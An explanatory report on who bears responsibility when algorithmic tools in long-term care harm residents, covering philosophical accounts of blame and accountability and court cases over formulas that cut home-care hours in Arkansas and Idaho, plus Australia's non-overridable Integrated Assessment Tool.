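# AI in Long-Term Care and Who Is Responsible for What Happens to Residents

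## Long-term care, the AI systems used in it, and what it means to be responsible

Long-term care is continuing help with daily living and health for people who are frail, disabled or living with dementia. It includes nursing and help with washing, dressing, eating and moving about, and people receive it at home, in assisted-living buildings and in nursing homes. The agencies, insurers and companies that pay for or provide this care now use software in many decisions about it, including how many hours of help a person gets, when an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay, how many staff work a shift, whom to check at night and what goes into the record. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the usual current sense, meaning that it learned its behaviour from data, while some is a formula that an official could work through on paper.

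An error in such a system can leave a frail person injured or without care. The harm can involve the developer that designed and built the system, the deployer (a care provider, insurer or agency) that put it to use, and the frontline worker (such as a nurse, carer, assessor or case manager) who acted on its output. Which of them should be held responsible depends on what each could have known and prevented, and on which of several meanings of "responsible" is intended.

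### Who receives care, who gives it and who pays

*Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* (Loveys, Prina and colleagues, 2022) starts from the World Health Organization's definition of long-term care, which covers people who have lost physical or mental capacity or are at risk of losing it. The aim is to maintain a level of ability consistent with their rights and dignity, and recovery is not part of the definition. The definition includes unpaid carers as well as paid staff. According to NCOA's *New Research Outlines the Promises and Risks of AI Use* (2026), the United States has nearly 63 million unpaid carers and about 3.2 million paid home care workers, who have low wages and high turnover.

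About 1.24 million people lived in the 14,742 certified US nursing homes in July 2025, according to KFF's *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* (2025). Their average age is 79, according to *Nursing Homes Making Significant Progress with Workforce*, from the industry association AHCA/NCAL. Berridge and Grigorovich (2022), in *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, note that 17% of residents are under 65. They also note that immigrant and racially marginalised women, often poorly paid and insecurely employed, do most of the hands-on work in the US and Canada.

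Who pays for care matters here because each payer has its own reasons to want software. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, is the main payer for 63% of US nursing-home residents. Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, is the main payer for 14%. The remaining 23% pay for themselves or have some other cover. Medicare does not generally cover long-term care, but it pays for up to 100 days of post-acute care (short-term nursing or rehabilitation) in a nursing home after a qualifying hospital stay. The same building can therefore house short-term patients whose insurers ask each week whether they still need to be there and residents who will live there until they die.

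Long-term care differs from hospital care in ways that affect who can catch a mistake. Hospital patients usually stay for days and have doctors on the wards, while nursing home residents depend on the same staff for months or years and doctors mostly visit. Residents receive an average of 3.85 hours of nursing care a day, according to KFF, including 2.3 hours from aides and about 40 minutes from a registered nurse. Registered nurses' time per resident fell by 19% between 2015 and 2025. A 2024 federal rule would have set minimum staffing levels, which only 19% of homes met at the time, but the Trump administration rescinded it in December 2025. In the AHCA/NCAL report, 90% of providers said they still find it hard to recruit.

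Many residents are also poorly placed to notice or contest an error. A resident with dementia may not remember that staff used to come more often. Others understand what has happened but keep quiet because they rely every day on the people they would be complaining about. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), written for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, summarises discussions in which English councils and technology suppliers raised the same worry about consent. They said that agreement may mean little when a person depends on the service and is unsure what the AI is doing.

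### What the systems decide

The systems fall into six groups by the decision they feed.

| Decision | What the system produces | Fixed rules or learned from data | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and hours | A care category, a budget or a number of hours, worked out from a scored assessment | Usually fixed rules, some with weights fitted once to past data | Public agency or assessor |
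| Insurance cover | A predicted length of stay | Learned from earlier patients' records | Insurer's case managers and reviewers |
| Staffing | Staff hours per shift, worked out from residents' recorded needs | Often a formula; some tools learn from data | Home manager |
| Monitoring | An alarm for a fall, an exit or a long stillness | Both | Carer on shift |
| Clinical assessment | A score for risk or pain | Both | Nurse |
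| Records | A draft note or a summary | Learned (language models) | The worker who signs it |

A fixed-rule system follows instructions that somebody wrote. Berridge and Grigorovich give the example of an alarm that goes off when a resident approaches a virtual fence. Somebody chose where that fence runs. In a learned system, the developer chooses the data and the training method, and the training produces the rule. A model that estimates the risk of a fall from thousands of records may combine age, medicines and sleep in proportions that no person picked and that its developer would struggle to describe. Many products mix the two, for instance by feeding a learned score into a written policy on how often to check a resident.

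Questions of responsibility arise with fixed rules as well as with learned systems. *Artificial intelligence applications in long-term care facilities* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) excludes algorithms that merely execute predefined procedures, which is sensible for a review of AI techniques but makes little difference to the person receiving care. A formula that halves someone's home help does the same damage whether an official chose the weights or a computer estimated them, and the assessor may be equally unable to explain the result. The difference is that, with a fixed rule, somebody could in principle have worked out every result in advance. If nobody did, it is because people kept the formula secret, never tried it on real cases, or assumed that someone else had.

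### How widely the systems are in use, and how well tested

Nobody has a good count of AI use in long-term care. Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector*, used a US Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Among nursing and residential care firms, the share answering yes rose from 3.1% in 2023 to 4.5% in 2025, compared with 8.3% for health care as a whole in 2025. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI tied to their electronic records, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, but that figure comes from a different survey that asked a different question.

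The 4.5% is probably too low, for two reasons. First, the survey question has changed. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau widened it in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use across all US businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, roughly double the level of mid-2025, and some unknown part of that rise comes from the new question. Second, in this sector, AI often isn't bought separately. In Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025), Scott Code of LeadingAge, the association of nonprofit providers of aging services, says that most AI reaches nursing homes as features inside software they already have, such as fall detection and clinical decision support. A manager who never bought "an AI system"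 may therefore answer in good faith that the facility doesn't use AI.

In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,085 providers used monitoring equipment with sensors, 63% used digital rostering and 73% kept digital care records, but the survey did not ask which of these products contained AI. Participation was voluntary, and the department warns against using the results to plan for the whole sector. Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* lists rostering, care planning and the monitoring of sleep, falls and toilet visits among the available uses of AI, but finds a poor understanding of how, or whether, care providers use them. The councils and suppliers in Lacey's briefing agreed that AI is already in use in English social care, some of it informally and without official approval. This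 lack of knowledge affects who is held responsible, because an inspector or a family investigating a fall will not ask about a risk score that they do not know exists.

AI in long-term care has also had little testing. Loveys and colleagues searched for trials up to January 2021 and found 31 articles, all from high-income countries. The trials had between four and 490 participants, with an average of about 71. Most tested social robots, mainly PARO, a mechanical baby seal, and the rest tested sensors in rooms or on wrists. The results were mixed and the risk of bias was high. None of the trials tested software that sets a person's hours of care, ends their insurance cover or decides how many carers come to work. Such software can change a resident's life more than PARO can, and it came into use without this kind of trial.

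More recent reviews are only slightly more encouraging. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care* (Mileski, Mendoza Torres and colleagues, 2026) graded 28 studies on nursing homes on a three-level scale of evidence, and none reached the top level. One study linked AI-enhanced health records with a 9% lower rate of falls with major injury among long-stay residents, but some prognostic tools did poorly at predicting which residents with advanced dementia would die. Many of the studies came from a single facility or had no control group, so a home that improved after buying the software may have been improving anyway.

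Work on language models is newer still. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that turned 40 recordings of real care in Austrian nursing homes into draft notes. Every summary contained something useful, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that AI tools for long-term care are still largely at the pilot stage and that older and disabled people are underrepresented in their training data.

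Providers rarely evaluate their own use of AI. In the UK survey of supported housing behind Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026), eight of 33 respondents had done so, and five of 40 had involved residents in decisions about AI. The sample is very small, but the results are consistent with a complaint in Lacey's briefing that organisations can show that a tool saves time far more easily than they can show how it affects people's wellbeing.

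### The kinds of responsibility

An invented case helps separate the meanings of "responsible". A nursing home uses a fall-risk score to decide how often staff check on residents at night. An 86-year-old woman with dementia arrives from hospital. She fell twice last month, but the hospital's letter about the falls never reached the home's records, and the software treats an empty field as "no falls", so her score is low. Under the home's policy, a low score means one check between midnight and six. She gets up at one o'clock, falls, breaks her hip and lies on the floor until a carer finds her at four.

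*Causal responsibility* concerns what brought the harm about. The lost letter, the treatment of empty fields, the single-check policy and the timing of the carer's round all contributed. So did the software, though a program can be responsible only in this causal sense.

*Moral blame* is criticism that a person deserves for what they did or failed to do. It would be unfair to blame the carer, although they were closest to the event, because they followed the schedule, had perhaps thirty other residents to look after and had never seen the hospital letter. But if a product manager at the developer, working hundreds of miles away, knew how the software handled empty fields and shipped it without a warning, that manager would deserve a good deal of blame.

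*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The home's manager must explain to the family and the inspector why the resident was checked once a night, even if the manager turns out to have done nothing wrong.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A party that is to blame for harm may pay nothing. A party may also have to pay without being to blame, since a company can be liable for the carelessness of its employees and, in some circumstances, its contractors.

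*Role responsibility* is forward-looking and consists of the duties that come with a job, such as the nurse's duty to assess a new resident, the developer's duty to test the software on incomplete records, and the manager's duty to check the number of falls after changing the night rounds. These duties exist before anything goes wrong. If the woman in the next room has the same faulty score but is unharmed, the same people have still failed in their duties.

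Most of this list comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, many discussions of computing use Hart's scheme, explicitly or implicitly. Hart also had a category of capacity, the ability to understand reasons and govern one's own conduct, which explains why the software appears only in the first entry of the list. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents, and most of the argument about care systems makes the same assumption.

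### Knowledge and control

Aristotle gave the two classic conditions for blame. The person must have known what they were doing and had control over it. Someone who acts in ignorance or under compulsion has an excuse.

Neither condition is all-or-nothing. Aristotle held that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant, and much of the dispute over care software is about whether someone's ignorance was their own fault. The manager in the example did not know about the empty fields, but that is a poor excuse if they could have found out by asking the developer one question or by comparing twenty scores with twenty residents the staff knew well. Similarly, a nurse may have the power to override a score, that is, to replace it with their own decision, but have little control in practice because they have four minutes per resident and a supervisor who wants a written reason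 for every departure from the software.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because that person can foresee what it will do and control it. A machine built on neural networks or similar methods acts on what it has learned, and its maker and operator are in principle unable to predict its future behaviour. Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control, so society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harms they cause.

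The invented case contains no such gap, because a programmer decided what an empty field means. It would come closer to one if the score came from a trained model, and the training data showed few falls among people newly arrived from hospital only because they had not been in the home long enough for anyone to record any. The model would then give new arrivals low scores, even though no one wrote that rule and no one at the developer or the home had thought of it.

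Sceptics reply that Matthias asks for the wrong kind of prediction. Anyone can know that some residents will get bad scores, and a developer can measure roughly how often and for which groups, even though nobody can say in advance which residents they will be. People who decide to use the system anyway do so knowingly and with control over the decision, so they remain answerable for it. An employer likewise answers for hiring, training and supervising new carers, even though it cannot predict what each one will do on a night shift. Coeckelbergh adds that a person affected by a decision made with AI may demand reasons for it, which "the model produced it" does not provide.

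The reply is convincing about accountability and role duties, because the home chose to tie its night checks to a score and can be asked why. It is less convincing about blame. If a home tested the model carefully, watched its results and still missed the pattern, it did what anyone could fairly expect, and no one deserves blame for some of the harm that remains. This is likely to be the rarer case, since the sector does so little testing. The reply also depends on someone having chosen to use the score. When the score arrives in an update to the records software, as Code's description of the market suggests it often will, the home may have become a deployer without deciding to.

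### Many hands, and the nearest pair

A harm can also go unanswered when knowledge and control were divided among many people. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) lists it first among four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and companies' insistence on owning software without accepting liability for it. All four predate modern machine learning and apply even to systems that use a simple formula.

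In the fall case, an analyst at the developer knew about the empty fields, a hospital clerk knew that the letter had gone astray, a regional director set the policy of one check, and a daughter knew about the falls but nobody asked her. Each did something small that looked reasonable from their position. Their combined knowledge would have been enough to prevent the injury, but someone needs the duty and the means to bring it together. This remedy differs from anything that would help with Matthias's gap, since a better understanding of neural networks would not have helped this woman.

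In practice, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to what happened, and seldom spreads evenly over so many people. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car built to collapse in a crash to protect the passengers. This person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, while the system and its owners escape it. In the example, this would be the night carer, whose name is on the round sheet at four o'clock.

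Well-meant rules can create a crumple zone, in which staff take the blame for failures they had little control over. Participants in Lacey's discussions insisted that accountability must remain with the professional who signs off the record or decision. But they also asked what a "human in the loop" is supposed to do in a busy service, and worried that an AI summary may shape a practitioner's judgement before any review begins. People also tend to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Holding the signing professional responsible for everything is fair to a nurse who can see the grounds for a score, has time to check them against the resident and can override it without penalty. When none of these conditions is met, the rule shifts blame to ward staff without changing the score.

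## Arkansas and Idaho: formulas that cut home-care hours

For about seventeen years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services decided how many hours of home care a frail or disabled person on Medicaid would receive. In January 2016 the department gave that decision to a formula, which cut some people's hours. Idaho had revised its formula for adults with developmental disabilities in 2011, and many of them also lost care. Both formulas followed fixed rules, so officials could have calculated the results in advance. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who sued Arkansas, found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

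### From questionnaire to weekly hours

In Arkansas, a nurse visited the client's home and entered answers to a 286-question assessment from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers that licenses its tools to software vendors. An interRAI algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), then used about 60 of the answers, on matters such as weight loss or ventilator use, to place the client in one of 23 tiers through a kind of flowchart. Each tier carried a fixed number of weekly hours, from six to 81. The department chose those numbers, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), and its nurses could not move a client to another tier, whatever they saw in the home.

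The algorithm therefore set only the ratio of hours between tiers, so that one tier might get two or three times as many as another, and the state decided how many hours to provide.

Most clients could now get fewer than 40 hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The old maximums were 48 hours in the programme for older people and 56 in the one for younger disabled adults. The new maximum was 81, but the higher tiers were for people who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe. Someone who could not get out of bed alone but breathed unaided could lose many hours of care. For some clients, scoring a three instead of a four on one of a handful of items removed dozens of hours a month.

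Tammy Dobbs was one of those who lost hours. She has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiffened hands. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an article for The Verge, describes her days under the old system, when a nurse had given her the maximum of 56 hours. An aide came at eight in the morning to get her up, help her in the bathroom and make breakfast. The aide returned at lunch and in the evening for dinner, housework and bed. Dobbs lay where the aide had placed her until the next visit, eleven hours later.

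In 2016 an assessor typed in Dobbs's answers and told her that she would now get 32 hours a week, about three and a half hours less each day. Her condition had not improved. Dobbs protested, but by her account the assessor did not seem to understand the result either. She started working out what to give up, weighing trips to church against a clean house.

Seven other clients, who later sued in state court, had lost 43% of their hours on average. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours to 19. She testified that she had to stay in soiled clothing, her skin became irritated, and she went without food because she could not prepare it. According to the plaintiffs' reading of the department's data up to May 2016, 47% of all clients in the programme lost hours and 43% gained them.

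### How the coding errors came to light

The first error emerged at a federal trial in October 2016, almost ten months after the formula took effect. The plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. The department had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). When Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who developed the algorithms, testified, De Liban asked him whether he could sort a person's assessment into a tier himself. Fries looked over Jacobs's numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and Jacobs would get her hours back.

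The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later estimated that this harmed about 19% of all clients. The vendor had also not coded cerebral palsy properly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. Fries quickly found the problem with Jacobs's tier, so checking a few dozen assessments by hand before launch would probably have caught at least one of these faults.

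Individual appeals did not catch the software's errors. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of those nine being Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. A client can dispute a nurse's note that she eats unaided, but she has no way of knowing that the software ignores her diabetes. Tech Policy Press points out that a successful appeal restores one person's benefits but leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else.

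Some officials nevertheless treated the appeals as a real opportunity. In emails Lecher saw, they discussed the cerebral palsy error and suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how a client was supposed to find a software fault the department had missed. One official eventually wrote that the department now knew people had gone without services they needed, and that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

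### What each party said about its part

According to De Liban, the nurses told clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." They were right that they had no say over the hours the computer produced, although they still chose the answers entered into it.

Douglas Zimmer, president of the Center for Information Management, the vendor, accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was his company's error but did not accept that the diabetes issue was. New York used the same version of the algorithm, and as far as the company knew, it was working correctly.

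Fries also would not call the diabetes omission an error. He described the choice between versions as very marginal, although his own report to the state rated the version that included diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas. He was much harder on the department, saying he always advised agencies to let existing clients keep their old hours or to change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust results. Arkansas did neither, which he called "really stupid". He was less troubled by whether clients could follow the algorithm. He said his washing machine isn't simple either, and that explaining the system was a job for whoever put it in place.

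The Arkansas Department of Human Services defended the new system as more objective than the nurses' system, which it said had invited favouritism. It also said that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal Medicaid agency, had approved the combined programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

That last point is a partial defense, because it means the department was not free to go on as before. But it does not excuse how the department made the change. The department set the hours for each tier, chose to apply them at once, and used the vendor's software without finding its faults. The vendor and Fries each knew part of the system well, but only the department could have delayed the cuts while someone checked the whole system.

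### What the Arkansas courts decided

Clients could challenge the cuts on two legal grounds. The first was the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars a state from taking a person's property without a fair procedure. American courts treat existing Medicaid benefits as property for this purpose, so an agency must tell the person why it wants to reduce them and give them a chance to object before it does.

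Jacobs used this route in federal court. Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. ruled that the department had not given her adequate notice and ordered it not to cut her hours until it explained the specific reasons in writing. The order covered only Jacobs, but the department promised in court to correct its notices for everyone. She lost on her other main claim, that the programme lacked "ascertainable standards", or rules clear enough for people to find out what they had to prove. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) dismissed her complaints about the hearing process without prejudice, so they could be raised in another case. Marshall had already refused, in July, to stop the state from using the assessment tool. The following summer he awarded $83,787.30 in legal fees and costs, which by then was due to Jacobs's estate, according to Justia's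 *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*.

When a court rules only that a notice was inadequate, the agency can make the same cut again with a better notice. Dobbs got her hours back after the federal ruling, then lost them again when the department revised its notices and resumed using the formula. She appealed, and the department quietly restored her hours. De Liban says this happened around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light, and suspects a connection.

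The second route was state law on how agencies make rules. Arkansas requires an agency to publish a notice describing a proposed rule, so that people can comment before it takes effect. The department's notice mentioned the merger of two programmes and a rise in a payment rate, but not RUGs, which appeared only in the accompanying 242-page packet. In December 2015, a month before the change, the department had also written to clients that the name of their services was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services".

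Bradley Ledgerwood, a client with cerebral palsy whose home-care hours had fallen from 56 to 32, sued with six others. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven. It found that they would probably win their claim about notice, and that money could not repair the harm they were suffering. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The department proposed an emergency rule and the state's Legislative Council approved it the same week, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported.

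Griffen held the department in contempt because the emergency rule contained the same formula and the public had no chance to comment on it. The Supreme Court reversed that order in 2019. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the majority held that the department had validly used the state's procedure for emergency rules. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, who had written the 2017 opinion, dissented. He wrote that the department had offered no evidence of an emergency and appeared to have got round Griffen's order "by running to the legislature". No court in the litigation decided whether the tiers made sense or whether 32 hours a week was enough for someone in Ledgerwood's condition.

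### Idaho: a court examines the formula

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court did look inside the formula. Idaho's tool produced an annual budget in dollars. It began with a constant and then added or subtracted an amount for each answer in the assessment:

budget = constant + sum of the adjustments for the person's recorded characteristics

For one plaintiff in 2011–12, the software started with a constant of $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Her care plan had to fit within the final figure.

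The state changed the formula's constant and weights in July 2011, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the notices that followed gave the new amount but no reason for the decrease. When clients asked how the state had calculated their budgets, it replied that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on their behalf in 2012.

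The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), written by Judge B. Lynn Winmill, describes how the state built the tool. Officials started with 3,512 client records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. The state replied that 733 was still a statistically significant sample. Winmill thought this missed the point, because so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. One region was already known to be under-represented.

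State officials estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of clients, or several hundred of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, but they had never checked the actual number. They also knew that the tool needed recalculating every year and had not done it. A programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test the tool but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit was under way.

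The state had once allowed clients to ask for a human review of the tool's figure, but had since abolished the process. Reviewers had often disagreed with the tool, raising 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This is not the tool's error rate across all clients, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

That left clients with a weak appeal process. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Hearing officers could not change a budget. Almost 39% of clients had no legal guardian or conservator, and nobody paid their service coordinators specifically for time spent on appeals. Clients could not bring their scored assessment booklet to the hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and wanted it kept confidential.

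To decide how much procedure the state owed these clients, Winmill applied the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. He ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to file four plans:

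- to let clients see the assessment material they needed and use it at a hearing
- to find each client a suitable representative before confirming a cut
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence it required
- to improve the tool and test it regularly

The third plan shows that the human part of a system can have vague standards. Idaho's formula was definite, but the officials who reviewed its results had no written rule to follow.

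Winmill left fixing the tool to the two sides, whose experts disagreed about it, and said he was not requiring perfection. He rejected the claim that the budget limits discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities. He also declined to rule that the cuts would put any particular plaintiff at serious risk of having to enter an institution, because that depended on each person's circumstances. Three months later, the court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave clients the right to inspect and copy the information behind their budgets, which ended the trade-secret defence.

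### Do formulas treat like cases alike?

The best argument for a formula is that discretion can treat similar people differently. Under the old Arkansas system, two nurses might have given two women with the same needs 30 hours and 45, without either woman knowing. CMS took this view when the state was looking for a way to carry on after Griffen's ruling. An official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The 43% of clients who gained hours may include people to whom nurses had given too few. A formula can also make a mistake easier to prove. Fries could check Jacobs's tier against the rules, but nobody could have checked a nurse's judgement that way.

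But clients complained that Arkansas never produced evidence of the favouritism it described. The state could easily have tested for it by sending two nurses separately to the same hundred clients and comparing the hours they awarded. The formula also standardises only the last step. Assessors still decide whether someone needs "supervision" or "assistance" in the toilet, and one recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. De Liban says his team found people whose scores varied wildly between assessments while their condition stayed the same, though Fries says studies suggest this is rare.

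A shared rule can also be wrong for everyone it covers, as happened to clients with cerebral palsy. Someone also has to decide which differences between people count. Diabetes problems, for example, counted in one version of the interRAI algorithm but not in another. Upturn's *Calculated Need* examined the formulas that five jurisdictions use for a related decision, whether a person qualifies for home care at all. It found that the formulas vary from place to place and concluded that they are subjective political tools.

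The consistency argument supports giving every assessor the same starting figure. It is a much weaker argument for forbidding them to depart from that figure, as Arkansas did and Australia has since done with its Integrated Assessment Tool. Fries, who believes in the formula more than most, recommended letting assessors depart from its result.

### What happened afterwards

Arkansas legislators let the RUGs rule through in 2018, though one told clients who had come to object that it was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state replaced the system in 2019. De Liban's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* describes the new one as technically simpler but in one respect harsher, because it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their services before they could appeal. The state later changed its rules so that benefits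 continue automatically during an appeal unless the client opts out.

In Idaho, the court's injunction restored about $30 million a year in benefits, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. While the state works on a replacement, each client keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011. The state agreed in a 2016 settlement to finish the replacement by 2020, and the judge then set a final deadline of 2022.

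The state and the plaintiffs' lawyers explain the delay differently. A paper presented to the Idaho Legislature (2026) says that the state was on course for June 2022 until the lawyers raised new concerns that spring. The lawyers blame the state's secrecy. Lutz's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the state wanted to base budgets on a different assessment while withholding its manual, and that a judge ruled in 2023 that it must disclose the manual in appeals or find another tool. In December 2024 the court appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, to speed up the process. The state was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

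interRAI's tools have spread to other states' disability programmes. Nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities in Nebraska have had their funding cut after an interRAI assessment, and Ohio and Indiana are introducing the tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). One Nebraskan, Nicholas Bessey, sued in May 2026 with the help of four nonprofits, including TechTonic Justice, which De Liban founded. Nebraska's DHHS announced on 31 August, in *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026), that it would seek an independent firm to evaluate the state's use of the tool.

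## Australia: an assessment algorithm that assessors may not overrule

Since 1 November 2025, software has calculated how much public money older Australians receive for care at home. An assessor interviews the client and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm turns those answers into a funding level under a programme called Support at Home. As in Arkansas, the assessor cannot move a client to another level. Under Australian law, a human official decides the level, but the health department has told assessment staff to accept whatever level the algorithm produces.

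### From the interview to a quarterly budget

The tool goes back to the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry whose February 2021 report recommended a new aged care programme and one assessment process in place of two. The department pays other organisations to carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). In October 2025, just before the new programme began, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

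The best account of how the tool works comes from internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The assessor talks with the older person and fills in the IAT, using one or more of 11 validated instruments where needed. These are standard tests or questionnaires with their own scoring, such as the Geriatric Depression Scale or the de Morton Mobility Index, and researchers have checked that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Few clients would go through all 11, because assessors use many of them only when a client meets particular criteria.

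The classification algorithm then works in three layers:

1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It takes account of how well the person's needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and similar help.

Suppose two women both need help to wash and cook. The first layer would treat them alike. If one lives with a daughter who does both for her, the second layer could distinguish between the two women. If the other also has a failing memory, which makes every task slower and riskier, the third layer might take that into account.

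The third layer consists of regression equations. Regression is a statistical method that uses past records to estimate how much each factor tends to add to a result. Idaho's budget tool similarly gave a weight to each recorded characteristic. Once the weights are set, the algorithm follows fixed rules, and an official with the equations could calculate any client's level by hand. The audit office therefore describes it as a rules-based algorithm.

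The algorithm can classify a person as ineligible for ongoing home support, place them in the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or assign them one of eight Support at Home levels. Each level has a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Support at Home program* (2025). Clients can save some of the budget for unplanned needs, such as when a family carer goes on holiday. They can carry over $1,000 or 10% of the quarterly amount, whichever is higher, according to the department's *Support at Home program classifications and budgets* (2026). The algorithm's levels are supplemented by short-term classifications, including one for restoring a person's independence and one for the last three months of life.

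A second algorithm puts each Support at Home client in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. A client can be assigned the right funding level and still go without care because the priority is wrong. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait that resulted from his priority category.

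### A decision-maker who must accept the result

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to funded care (section 65) and decides their classification level (section 78). A senior official gives the delegate the legal power to make these decisions. The delegate must decide the classification level using criteria, methods or procedures prescribed in the Aged Care Rules.

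On 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual. A message prepared for assessment staff instructed them not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. Managers who phoned the assessment organisations had talking points to the same effect. If the tool produced an ongoing level 5, the assessor would accept it.

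The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. Assessors may use it to recommend one of the short-term pathways, transition care after a hospital stay, or a place in a care home. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations through contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Even so, an assessor who used the override to move a client from level 3 to level 4 would have created a contract problem for their employer.

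In its messages, the department said the new manual "clarified" when overrides were allowed. The staff who prepared its list of questions and answers were blunter. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used clinical judgement when they filled in the tool, and that the department would monitor and update the algorithm.

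Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, looked for the legal basis of the ban. He told the Senate that a user guide for assessors forbade overrides and cited section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, but that this section did not mention overrides (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). Scarr sits on the committee that examines such rules before they take full effect, and nobody had suggested to its members that such guidelines would follow.

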